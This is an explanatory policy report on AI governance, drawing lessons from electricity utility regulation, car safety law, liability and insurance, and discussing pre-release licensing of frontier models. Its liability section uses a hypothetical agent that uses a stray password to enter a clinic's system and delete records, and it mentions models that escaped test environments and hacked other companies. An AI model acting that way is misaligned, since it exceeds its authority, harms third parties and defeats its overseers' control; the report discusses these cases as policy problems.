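American Affairs describes the next step as "one big division problem". If the company needs to collect $130 million and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, the average price is 13 cents. If it sells 1.25 billion and its costs barely change, the price drops to 10.4 cents. Growth therefore suited both utilities and their customers for decades. State commissions still use versions of this formula, so disputes over data centres and household power bills are often about which customers should pay for new infrastructure.

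In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson analysed how the formula encourages a company to overbuild. Suppose the company can raise money at 6% a year but may earn 8% on what it invests. It needs more power and could build either of two plants that produce the same amount. The figures leave out depreciation and taxes.

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $100m | $20m |
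| Running costs per year | $1m | $5m |
| True yearly cost (running costs + 6% of capital) | $7m | $6.2m |
| What customers pay (running costs + 8% of capital) | $9m | $6.6m |
| Extra profit per year | $2m | $0.4m |

Plant B is cheaper, but the company earns five times as much extra profit from Plant A. In the general model, the company chooses its equipment as if capital cost less than it really does:

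apparent cost of capital = r − λ(s − r) ÷ (1 − λ)

Here r is the real cost of capital, s is the allowed return, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how tightly the limit on returns restricts the company. With r at 6%, s at 8% and λ at 0.5, the apparent cost is 4%.

The result depends on the allowed return being above the real cost of money, and on the commission constantly holding the company to that return. In practice, prices often stayed the same until the company or its customers asked for a review, so a company could keep any savings it made between reviews. Economists who looked for overbuilding in the 1970s got mixed results. Commissions could also refuse to let a company charge customers for a bad investment. Some did so in the 1980s, when nuclear plants ran far over budget. Research that Lyon and Wilson cite found that other owners of nuclear plants in the same states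 then cut their investment.

### Holding companies and farms

State commissions could inspect the local electricity company but had little power over its owner in another state. By 1932 eight holding companies, which exist to own other companies, controlled almost three-quarters of the private electricity industry. Many owned their local companies through several layers of other companies, which let investors control a very large business with a small investment.

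Suppose that $100 million of power plants are financed with $80 million of bonds and non-voting shares and $20 million of voting shares. Half the voting shares, or $10 million, is enough for control. If a holding company raises that $10 million in the same proportions, half of its own voting shares cost $1 million. With another holding company on top, $100,000 controls all $100 million of plants. But if the plants lose 10% of their value, the power company's voting shares lose half of theirs. The first holding company then owns $5 million of shares against $8 million of bonds and non-voting shares that must be paid first, so its voting shares are worthless and investors in the company above it lose everything.

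Holding companies could also sell services to their own local companies at inflated prices. Those charges counted as operating costs in the formula, so customers paid them. Phenomenal World adds that the pyramids pushed risk onto small investors. Several of the largest collapsed in the Depression, and Insull fled to Europe to avoid charges of larceny and embezzlement.

The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 made these groups register with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets. It generally limited each group to one connected system and banned the taller pyramids. Another law that year put interstate sales of wholesale power under federal control. This closed a gap the Supreme Court had created in 1927 by barring states from setting those prices, much the same gap that *Wabash* had opened for railways. The number of registered holding companies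 fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958, which shows that the law broke up the groups, but not that it lowered power prices. Congress repealed the Act in 2005.

Only about 11% of farms had electricity from a power company in 1935. Private companies said that farms were too far apart to repay the cost of lines. The duty to serve did not help much, because companies could generally charge distant customers for the line. The Rural Electrification Administration, created in 1935, lent money at low interest to cooperatives, which built and owned the lines. The share of farms with electricity reached about a third in 1940, 78% in 1950 and more than 90% by the mid-1950s.

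Between 1935 and 1950, the number of farms with electricity rose from about 750,000 to more than 4 million, while the total number of farms fell from 6.8 million to 5.4 million. Poor farms closing could therefore explain only part of the rise in the share with electricity. The loans were not the only other cause. Farm incomes recovered, and private companies extended their own lines, sometimes to keep cooperatives out. Still, these companies had connected only about one farm in nine in half a century, so they probably would not have reached most of the rest by 1950 without the programme.

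Public ownership made less difference to prices than its supporters hoped. *Ownership and the Price of Residential Electricity*, a study of more than 15,000 local markets, found that public suppliers charged households slightly less than private ones in 1935, and that the gap had almost vanished by 1940. It suggests that private companies kept prices down partly because towns could threaten to take over. If so, a public alternative may also help customers who stay with private companies.

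### Did the commissions lower prices?

Until 1962, most economists assumed that state regulation lowered electricity prices. George Stigler and Claire Friedland then compared states' prices from the early 1920s, when about a third of the states had not yet adopted regulation. After allowing for differences in city population, income, fuel prices and hydroelectric power, they found that prices in regulated states were less than 5% lower, and the difference was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

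The number was wrong because the pair had coded regulated states as 10 instead of 1 and used common logarithms instead of natural ones, as Sam Peltzman explained in Chicago Booth Review (1993). If regulation really cut prices by 25%, the change would be −0.125 in common logarithms. The wrong code divides that estimate by ten, to −0.0125, which, read as a natural logarithm, is a fall of just over 1%. When Peltzman reran the analysis on the original data, regulation appeared to cut prices by about a quarter and raise output by more than half, though the result was still statistically weak.

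By then, according to ProMarket (2022), the original finding had inspired Stigler's 1971 theory of regulatory capture, in which he stressed that a few companies can organise more easily than millions of customers.

Comparing states at a single date has a deeper problem, because states that chose regulation may have been different to begin with. A 1978 study by Gregg Jarrell found that the early adopters had lower prices than other states before they acted, and that their prices then fell more slowly. He concluded that the companies had captured the commissions. But higher prices can also mean that a commission has stopped cities from forcing prices so low that a company won't build, in which case investment should have risen.

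Lyon and Wilson tested this with census figures at five-year intervals from 1902 to 1937. They found that investment fell, and estimated that private generating capacity in the average regulated state would have been 75% higher in 1937 without state regulation. The effect was largest where cities were growing fastest. The estimate was 195% for California and 2% for New Hampshire. They found no statistically significant effect in their simplest calculation, so the size of these estimates depends on how they modelled differences between states. *Regulatory capture and the price of electricity* (Upadhyaya and Mixon, 1995) examined changes in prices over time and also found signs that regulators responded more to the companies.

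Less investment is consistent with Averch and Johnson, because a company can build too much plant for the power it sells and still sell too little power. The evidence slightly favours capture in the early decades. But states without a commission still had city franchises, so the studies compare two kinds of regulation, and none shows what an unregulated monopoly would have charged.

### Which parts of AI resemble a utility?

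Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he sees "a future where intelligence is a utility like electricity or water". He may only have meant that people will pay for it by the unit. In law a utility also has duties, and Sitaraman's *AI as a Public Utility* (2026) explains how American lawmakers decided which businesses should have them. Utilities usually provide a service that many other activities depend on, and they face weak competition because, for example, fixed costs are very high or customers find it hard to switch supplier. There was never a strict test, and at various times the category has included blacksmiths, grain elevators and banks.

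The popular case for running AI as a public utility compares AI models to electric infrastructure. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) makes this comparison for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Narechania and Sitaraman's *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) divides the AI industry into four layers and proposes different rules for each. The company names below come partly from Equitable Growth's *The AI Technology Stack* (2025).

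| Layer | Leading companies | Main tools proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, TSMC, ASML | Equal access while chips are scarce; subsidies that help new competitors |
| Cloud computing (rented data-centre capacity) | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Separation from other businesses; equal access at published prices; easier switching; a public alternative |
| Models | Include OpenAI and Google | Equal access for companies that build applications; common technical standards |
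| Applications | Many | Few directly; competition should improve if the layers below are open |

Cloud computing is the part of AI that most resembles a public utility. Almost everything else in AI depends on computing capacity, and switching providers is slow and expensive. Ali (2025), in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, puts the three largest companies' share of the market at roughly two-thirds. These companies also develop or invest in AI models, so they may compete with their own customers.

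Suppose a cloud company spends $40 on computing for a job and charges an outside model developer $60 for it. The developer has $35 of other costs and can sell the finished job for $90, so it loses $5. The cloud company's own model business has the same other costs and sells at the same price, so the company as a whole makes $15. An equal-access rule could require the cloud company to charge its own model business $60 as well. That business would then lose $5 on paper, but the cloud business would make $20, so the company as a whole would still make $15 and the outside developer would still lose $5.

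Separation removes a cloud company's motive to drive model developers out of business, because the company has no models of its own. Narechania and Sitaraman point to the Hepburn Act's ban on railways carrying most of their own goods. They prefer separation partly because it is easier to enforce. An official can see whether a company owns a model business, but proving unequal treatment requires either a detailed examination of prices and service or a complaint from a customer that depends on the company. A separated company could still overcharge everyone, so Narechania and Sitaraman would add equal-access rules and, in some cases, price control.

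Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Seattle Democrat, wants to separate the companies that own AI infrastructure from those that own AI systems. Her model is the law that separated ordinary banks from investment banks after the 1929 crash. Amazon, based in her district, would have to sell one side or the other, according to Saxena's *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (2026). Her framework also includes federal charters for AI companies and board seats for representatives of unions and the public interest, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

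Public provision would mean a government-run cloud that competes with private ones, which is different from the government owning shares in AI companies. Japan began building a supercomputer for AI companies on this model. A white paper listed in the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* suggests that, if the AI boom collapses, Congress could turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud. Electricity prices in the 1930s are modest evidence for this approach, since the threat of a public supplier seems to have restrained what private ones charged. But a town could realistically buy its local power company, while a public cloud would need to be very large to put competitive pressure on Amazon.

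### Rivals, falling prices and changing products

Households in 1910 could usually buy power from only one company, whereas AI users today can choose among several models. *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026) argues that the second- or third-best model will be more than enough for the average person. New competitors have also appeared unexpectedly. Sitaraman acknowledges in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* that DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, matched or beat the American leaders with a fraction of their resources.

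Shepherd (1992) argued in *Regulation and Efficiency* that competition can safely replace the regulation of an old monopoly once there are at least five or six strong, comparable rivals and new ones can enter easily. The market for AI models may meet the first condition, depending on how comparable its companies are, but the cost of a frontier model makes entry hard. Cloud computing does not meet the first condition because it has only three dominant suppliers.

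Narechania and Sitaraman reply that competition between models is less secure than it looks, because every developer needs chips and computing from the layers below. They add that models with published weights still have to run on someone's hardware. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that an AI bust, like those in the railway industry, could also let the dominant companies absorb their rivals. These are good reasons to watch the cloud layer closely, but weaker reasons to control chatbot prices while several companies compete.

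Falling prices are a bigger problem for cost-of-service rules. Suppose a company buys $500 million of chips, spreads the cost over five years and spends $50 million a year to run them. With an 8% return, and leaving out taxes, the formula gives:

Year 1: $50m + $100m + (8% × $500m) = $190m

Year 3: $50m + $100m + (8% × $300m) = $174m

The regulated price for the same amount of computing falls by 8% in two years. If newer chips let a competitor charge half as much, the regulator must either let the first company lose its customers or protect it from the competitor. The ICC chose protection when it limited the Southern Railway's price cuts. American electricity regulators made a similar mistake after 1978, when they set prices to attract new generators and left customers paying billions of dollars more than the market rate. Equal access and separation avoid most of this problem because regulators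 don't have to calculate the right price.

AI products also change in ways that electricity does not. A kilowatt-hour is the same from any supplier and in any year, so a commission can define what it is pricing. A model may improve, get worse at some task or disappear within months. Narechania and Sitaraman answer that the industry's structure changes much less than its products, and that chips and cloud computing will remain bottlenecks whatever the next model can do. That is a fair answer for rules about ownership and access, but it works less well for price rules, even in the cloud, where companies are moving from selling plain computing power to more specialised services.

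The Spectator Australia's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) objects to treating AI as a single thing, because governments never wrote one code for every use of electricity and instead regulated houses and toasters separately. That is true of products, but governments also put special duties on the companies that generated and delivered the power. A legislature could likewise regulate cloud computing as a utility and leave medical software to the medical regulator.

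### Who would gain from the rules?

Insull's enthusiasm for state commissions is a reason for caution when the head of a leading AI company talks about utilities. An entry rule like Wisconsin's could protect today's AI leaders from new competitors like DeepSeek. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) suggests that capture becomes more likely over time when a government sets prices and controls entry, as it did for railways, trucking and electricity. A law that only separates businesses doesn't set prices or control entry, although companies would still lobby over which businesses must be separated.

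R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects more broadly that every technological revolution brings calls for central control, always with the same arguments. Supporters of lighter rules often add that regulation discourages invention. Narechania and Sitaraman think that utility rules can encourage it. They argue that investors may refuse to fund a start-up if a dominant platform could copy or crush it, and they credit equal-access rules with helping internet applications to grow. The Supreme Court, however, warned in a 2004 telephone case that forcing a company to share its facilities may weaken everyone's incentive to build them.

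Electricity also gives some evidence on open access. From the late 1990s, regional operators opened American transmission lines to independent generators. Many more generators entered the market, but their entry did not lower the prices consumers paid. More competition in one layer of an industry may therefore do little for the public if companies in another layer keep the savings.

The duty to serve would need changes to apply to AI models. A model developer may need to turn away someone who wants help with a cyberattack, while an electricity company rarely needs to know how a customer will use its power. Utility law has always allowed some exceptions to equal access, and Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that cloud or model companies could screen their users, or that the government could license them. They concede that compliance costs might keep new companies out.

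## How were cars made safer, and would liability, insurance and recalls work for AI?

A carmaker sells a dangerous machine to millions of people and has little say in how they use it, whereas a power company keeps control of its own equipment. AI developers are in much the same position as carmakers. Governments regulated cars first, then drivers, and only much later manufacturers.

### Walking pace

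Britain limited the speed of road vehicles before anyone had built a practical car. The *Locomotive Act 1861* capped steam engines at 10 miles an hour on open roads and 5 in towns. In 1865 Parliament cut the limits to 4 and 2. Each engine also needed a crew of three, one of whom walked 60 yards ahead with a red flag, according to *1865 Locomotive Act* on Grace's Guide. Parliament dropped the flag in 1878, but somebody still had to walk at least 20 yards in front.

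These rules suited a heavy engine that frightened horses and broke up the road surface. They also covered the much lighter petrol cars that arrived in the 1880s, because the law made no distinction. In 1896 Parliament exempted vehicles under three tons from them. The new Act, reproduced in vLex's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896*, required these vehicles to carry a bell and, at night, a lamp, and limited them to 14 miles an hour. Twenty years later, Commercial Motor's *The Law of Locomotives* still gave the limits for heavy engines as 4 and 2 miles an hour.

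Motorists blamed the old Acts for Britain's late start in carmaking. The Acts can explain a decade of delay at most, since Karl Benz patented his petrol car in 1886. The United States had no such national law, but its car industry did not start noticeably earlier than Britain's.

### Making drivers answerable

A speed limit is hard to enforce if nobody can identify the driver. The 1865 Act had required owners to display their name and address on the engine, according to Mental Floss' *Ridiculous U.K. Traffic Laws of Yore*. New York began registering cars in 1901. Britain introduced number plates and driver licences in 1903, but had no compulsory driving test until 1935. South Dakota did not require licences until 1954. During the 1920s, American states began to standardise their traffic codes, and fuel taxes paid for better roads.

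Identifying a careless driver did not help a victim if the driver had no money. Massachusetts made liability insurance compulsory in 1927, and Britain in 1930. Insurance can also make people less careful, because the insurer pays for their mistakes. In a 2004 study of American states, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found that compulsory insurance reduced the number of uninsured drivers, which made victims more likely to receive compensation, but also led to more road deaths.

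Britain's driver rules had a better result in 1935, when a 30-mile-an-hour limit in towns and the driving test both took effect. Road deaths fell from 7,343 to 6,502 in a year and stayed near 6,600 until the war, even though traffic was growing. But 1934 was a record year for deaths, so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway. The two measures also came too close together to separate their effects.

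### Turning to the manufacturers

For decades, American safety campaigns concentrated on driver behaviour, because police reports recorded which driver broke which rule and were less likely to record that a rigid steering column had killed someone. Carmakers encouraged this focus, and the courts mostly agreed with them. In *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), a federal appeals court ruled that a company had no duty to design its cars to be safe in collisions, even though it could foresee them.

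Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, attacked this view in *Unsafe at Any Speed* in 1965. ABC 17 News recounts that he also criticised the government for standards so lax that drivers had to be perfect to avoid an accident. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise before a Senate committee. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966 with no opposing votes. About 51,000 people died on American roads that year. Road deaths were easy to count and had exceeded 18,000 in 1923, but the federal government took over forty years to act.

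The Act let a federal agency, now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), set standards for new vehicles. Manufacturers certify their own compliance and do not need approval before they sell a car. The first standards took effect in 1968 and covered seat belts, windscreens and steering columns that collapse on impact. In the same year, another appeals court rejected the reasoning in *Evans*. It held in *Larsen v. General Motors* that collisions are a foreseeable result of driving, so a manufacturer must take reasonable care to limit the injuries they cause.

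The 1966 Act also made manufacturers tell owners about safety defects, and from 1974 manufacturers had to repair those defects for free. They can identify each car's owner from state registration records, so number plates helped to make recalls possible. Still, a substantial minority of recalled cars never get the repair.

In their 1990 history of the agency, Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued that it had retreated from setting standards to ordering recalls. Courts had sent back several of its early standards, while a recall was easier to defend because it concerned a specific defect. Mashaw and Harfst thought recalls did much less for safety, because a recall only returns a car to its intended design, while a standard can improve the design of every new car. Insurers wanted standards, and when the agency cancelled a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts, the insurer State Farm sued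 and won in the Supreme Court in 1983.

### What happened to deaths

The table gives deaths per mile, because Americans now drive far more than they did a century ago.

| Year | US deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|
| 1923 | 18.65 |
| 1950 | 7.2 |
| 1960 | 5.1 |
| 1966 | 5.5 |
| 1975 | 3.35 |
| 2000 | 1.53 |
| 2019 | 1.11 |
| 2021 | 1.38 |
| 2026 (first half) | 1.02 |

The first figure is from the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*. The others are federal figures, which count only deaths within 30 days of a crash on a public road. The latest is an early estimate reported in Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*. The second half of a year is usually somewhat worse than the first.

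The rate fell by about 3% a year between 1923 and 1966, before there were any federal standards, and by about the same amount each year between 1966 and 2026. But it had stopped falling by the early 1960s and was rising when Congress passed the 1966 Act. Nobody knows whether the old trend would have resumed without the Act, so the similar long-term rates of decline don't show that the Act did nothing.

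NHTSA has a more direct way to measure the effect of vehicle design. Its researchers estimate how much each device reduces the risk of death in a crash, then work backwards from actual deaths. If seat belts cut the risk by 45% and 55 people die while wearing them, about 100 would have died without them, so the belts saved 45. Adding up such effects, NHTSA estimated that the average vehicle on the road in 2012 had a 56% lower risk of death for its occupants than one from the late 1950s. Applied to the 1960 death rate, that gives:

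5.1 × (1 − 0.56) = 2.2

The actual rate in 2012 was 1.1. Very roughly, safer vehicles more than halved the death rate, and everything else, including divided highways, emergency medicine and less drunk driving, halved it again. This is rough because the death rate also includes pedestrians and motorcyclists, whom most of these devices do not protect.

In 2024 the agency published a fuller estimate for the years 1968 to 2019. The yearly figures in Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, add up to about 552,000 lives saved because of the rules and 309,000 saved by equipment that manufacturers fitted voluntarily. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, which is based on that study, credits the standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths, roughly the sum of both. The study puts the total cost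 of the technology at about $1 trillion and its economic benefits, such as avoided medical bills and lost work, at $3.7 trillion, or more than $17 trillion if the value of life and health is included.

Even the 552,000 depends partly on drivers, because the rule requiring belts in new cars achieved much less before laws required people to wear them. New cars had carried belts since 1968, but New York passed the first state law requiring people to wear them in 1984. Other states soon followed, and the number of lives that Simons and colleagues credit to the rules rose from 1,541 in 1983 to 6,159 in 1988. In the agency's earlier estimate, which Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA* summarises, belts accounted for more than half of all lives saved.

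Drivers' habits can also change for the worse. The death rate rose by about a quarter between 2019 and 2021, when cars were no less safe but more people were speeding on emptier roads. The United States has done worse than other countries where people drive similar vehicles. Leonard Evans, a former General Motors researcher, calculated that American road deaths fell by about 16% between 1979 and 2002, while those in Britain, Canada and Australia fell by around half. He thought Americans had paid too much attention to vehicles and too little to drivers.

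### Did safer cars encourage riskier driving?

Sam Peltzman, the economist who later corrected the electricity price study, made a stronger objection in 1975. He argued that drivers balance safety against speed and convenience, so they take more risks if a crash is less likely to kill them. Suppose that 1,000 crashes kill 100 occupants, and new equipment cuts the chance of death in each crash by 20%. If drivers have 25% more crashes as a result, the number of dead occupants is back to 100:

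1,250 × 8% = 100

Pedestrians have no such equipment, so more of them die and the total rises.

Peltzman used figures from 1947 to 1965 to predict how many people would have died in later years without the standards. Actual deaths up to 1972 were close to his prediction. Fewer occupants died than he predicted, but more pedestrians did. He concluded that riskier driving had cancelled out the benefit of the standards.

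Critics soon found weaknesses in Peltzman's analysis. Leon Robertson pointed out that it counted motorcyclists with pedestrians while motorcycling was growing quickly, which would raise deaths in that group however car drivers behaved. John Graham and Steven Garber showed in 1984 that modest changes to the form of Peltzman's equations moved the estimate from no effect to thousands of lives saved. Peltzman also had to separate the effect of the standards from the effects of everything else that changed across the country after 1966.

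Belt-use laws allow a better test because states adopted them in different years. In 2003, Cohen and Liran Einav used those dates and found that the laws reduced deaths among occupants, with no significant increase among pedestrians and cyclists. They also found that belts saved fewer lives than the government had assumed. Some drivers probably take more risks in safer cars, but the evidence is against Peltzman's claim that this cancels the whole benefit.

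### Who pays when an AI agent causes harm?

The main legal tools for cars were negligence claims, strict liability and compulsory insurance. All three could apply to AI agents. Some harms fall on the agent's own user. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites an agent that spent $31 on a dozen eggs. The user at least has a contract with the company, unlike a stranger harmed by an agent.

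Suppose a bookkeeping firm tells an AI agent to clear out old files. The agent finds a password that a medical clinic once shared with the firm, uses it to log in to the clinic's system, and deletes the appointment records, which costs the clinic $400,000. Suppose also that 20,000 businesses use the agent and it causes ten such incidents a year. A safeguard would cost the developer $1 million a year and prevent eight of the ten.

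Under negligence, the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Courts often ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented. Here, the safeguard costs less than the $3.2 million in harm from the eight incidents it prevents, so a developer without it is negligent. A developer that installs it owes nothing for the two remaining incidents. Under strict liability, the developer pays for any harm the agent causes, however careful the developer was. The table shows what the developer spends each year on the safeguard and on compensation, assuming that courts make a negligent developer pay for all ten incidents.

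| Rule | Without safeguard | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if every victim can prove it | $4m | $1m |
| Negligence, if one victim in five can prove it | $0.8m | $1m |
| Strict liability | $4m | $1.8m |

Installing the safeguard saves the developer money under strict liability, and also under negligence if victims can prove their case. If only one in five victims can prove negligence, leaving the safeguard out is cheaper. This is a realistic danger with AI because the developer holds most of the test results and logs. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) recommends much fuller documentation, and argues that good records would help responsible developers by reducing their legal exposure. Strict liability would not entirely remove the problem of proof, because the clinic would still have to show that this agent deleted its records.

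The bookkeeping firm may also be at fault. It could have blocked the agent's access to stored passwords at almost no cost, but it has little reason to do so if the developer always pays. Courts could instead divide the blame, say 70% to the developer and 30% to the firm. Under joint and several liability, the clinic could still collect the full $400,000 from either one, and a developer that paid it all could then claim $120,000 from the firm.

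Compulsory insurance would pay the clinic even if the company at fault had gone bankrupt. Across 20,000 businesses, yearly losses average $200 per business without the safeguard and $40 with it. An insurer that based its premiums on these losses would give customers a reason to choose the safer agent, much as fire insurers once rewarded approved wiring.

### The liability clause in the SAFE AI Act

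Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), mentions civil penalties but not liability. Civil penalties go to the government, so they would not help the clinic. The draft text that followed in early December would help the clinic because it makes developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

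The clause fits the clinic's case well, because nobody told the agent to log in to the clinic's system. It seems less suited to deliberate misuse, because if a criminal orders an agent to break into a hospital and it does, the action is not obviously unintended. Courts would also have to decide whose intention counts when a user gives a vague order. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and its sponsors have not yet introduced it as a bill.

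Another proposal in Congress, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). In September, senators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That is close to a negligence standard, but an official would enforce it without waiting for victims to sue.

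The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has written a stricter model law for states. It would make developers pay for catastrophic harm even if the victim could not prove negligence, a defect or a lack of human control. The European Union has chosen a middle course. It abandoned a separate directive on AI liability in 2025, but its new product liability rules, due to apply from 9 December 2026, cover software. Victims will not need to prove negligence but will generally need to prove a defect.

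Opponents of heavy liability say it delays useful technology. In the Washington Examiner's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (2026), Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer note that more than 278,000 people died on American roads between 2018 and 2024, after Congress failed to pass two bills to speed up driverless cars. They accept that the bills would not have prevented all of those deaths. The bills would probably have prevented few of them, because Waymo did not open a fully driverless service to the general public until 2020, and then only in suburbs of Phoenix.

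Frazier and Thierer also cite a claim that lawsuits helped stop progress in aviation. American companies built about 17,800 light aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1993. In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over small aircraft more than 18 years old. Production recovered to nearly 3,000 by 2000, which suggests that liability contributed to the collapse but was not the main cause.

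### Can a developer recall a model?

A developer can recall a model more thoroughly than a carmaker can recall a car, provided the model runs only on servers the developer controls. The developer can withdraw or replace the model for every customer at once, whereas a car recall usually depends on owners taking their cars to a garage. The main drawback is for customers who have built products around the old version and find that the new one behaves differently.

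Recalls are of little use against the most serious kinds of misuse once a model's weights are public. Hosting sites can remove their copies, but no register shows who has downloaded the model or what they have changed. The developer can publish a corrected version, but users who want the dangerous behaviour will keep the old one.

Liability could still influence a developer's decision to publish a model's weights. Under the Future of Life Institute's strict-liability proposal, victims could sue for up to six years after discovering an injury, and a developer could not use contracts to make others cover its costs. A developer that remained liable after publishing the weights would have to consider the cost of misuse before release, while it can still reduce the risk. It might also stop publishing weights altogether, which would hurt researchers and small companies that depend on them. Foreign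 developers with no assets in the country could ignore the law, so it might mainly discourage domestic ones.

### Can insurers price a catastrophe?

Car insurers can predict their total claims because they have many customers and crashes are mostly independent of one another. An insurer with a million customers, each with a 5% chance of a claim in a given year, expects 50,000 claims a year, and the actual number will usually be within 1% of that.

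AI losses may not be independent, because thousands of customers use the same model. If one flaw made the agent cause a $400,000 loss at each of the 20,000 businesses in the earlier example, the insurer would owe $8 billion after collecting about $4 million in premiums that year. American insurers are wary even of ordinary AI claims. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for them, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

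The rarest disasters are harder still to insure, because insurers have no record to estimate the odds from. Suppose an AI-assisted attack could cause $50 billion of damage. The average yearly cost would be $50 million if the chance each year were one in a thousand, but $2.5 billion if it were one in twenty. Experts could reasonably disagree by that much, and an insurer that guesses too low may go bankrupt.

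The developer might also go bankrupt. A company with $10 billion of assets can't pay for $50 billion of damage, so liability gives it less reason to prevent the $40 billion it can't cover. Takata, which made defective airbags for tens of millions of cars, filed for bankruptcy in 2017 with far more claims than it could pay.

Congress faced this problem with nuclear power in 1957. Under the present version of the Price-Anderson Act, each reactor's owner buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the owners contribute to a pool, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The owners aren't liable for anything above that, and Congress would decide how to handle the remaining losses. A similar pool for AI developers would give each one a financial reason to watch the others, but with so few companies it would be much smaller than the worst losses. Private insurance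 can probably cover deleted files and faulty purchases once insurers have enough claims data. Insurance for catastrophes would need government backing, and its premiums would be too uncertain to show how safe a model is.

### Will users take the blame first?

There are signs that AI could repeat the early history of the car, when drivers were blamed more readily than car designs. After the fatal Uber crash, prosecutors charged the person behind the wheel. In 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed partly shielding developers from lawsuits if they disclose how they train and specify their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). Investigators can also read a user's instructions more easily than they can trace a flaw in training, just as police could measure skid marks more easily than they could judge a steering column.

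But some of the AI incidents of 2026 had no careless user to blame. Jacobs complains of models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. A company that tests its own model is like a carmaker that is also the driver. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, advises Congress to make a person or company legally responsible whenever a model acts without human oversight. This would stop a developer from arguing that the machine acted alone.

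Misuse is more difficult. *Larsen* required only that a carmaker take reasonable care against dangers it could foresee, which can include crime. That is far short of making a carmaker liable every time a criminal misuses one of its cars, an unreasonable rule that Alliance for the Future's *The Wrong Fix*, a critique of New York's RAISE Act, asks readers to imagine. Hyundai and Kia sold millions of cars in America without an engine immobiliser, a common anti-theft device. Thefts soared after videos showed how to start the cars with a USB cable, and in 2023 the companies agreed to a settlement with owners worth about $200 million.

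## Should a frontier model need a licence before release?

Lawsuits and recalls mostly deal with harm that has already happened, while a licence applies before release. A Senate bill introduced in December 2026 would require one, and a House draft comes close to doing so. The federal government had already held back several models that summer without a new statute.

### How a licence would work

The law first has to say which models need a licence. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 law review note, explains that the cost condition would have exempted larger and larger models as training became cheaper. One projection put the cost of a 10^26-operation training run at about $155 million in 2024 but only $31 million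 in 2029, and the bill gave officials no power to lower the $100 million threshold.

OpenAI asked Congress in September for rules based on what models can do, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). A capability threshold should last longer than one based on cost, but someone has to test a model to find out whether the law covers it.

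The developer then files its evidence, which would normally include its own test results, the safeguards it has added, how it protects the weights from theft, and what it will do if something goes wrong. Because the developer chooses which tests to run and profits from an early release, government staff or outside evaluators repeat some of the tests and add their own.

Regulators need a standard for judging test results, and its wording matters a great deal. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress that would let the government block a model only if it poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico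 Reports* (2026). Suppose evaluators see a 1-in-200 chance that a model will help someone kill 20,000 people over the next year. The expected toll is 100 deaths, but lawyers could argue for months about whether that risk is "imminent". Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

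Somebody must then decide, usually by a deadline, and the law has to specify what happens if the deadline passes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework under which CAISI must test each model but cannot block it, and the developer may go ahead if CAISI does not finish in time. The strength of such a rule depends on whether CAISI has enough staff to finish testing on time.

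Developers retrain models after approval, connect them to new tools and give them more computing power, and any of these changes can make a model more dangerous. A licence must therefore require the developer to report serious incidents, apply again after major changes, and stop offering the model if the regulator suspends the licence.

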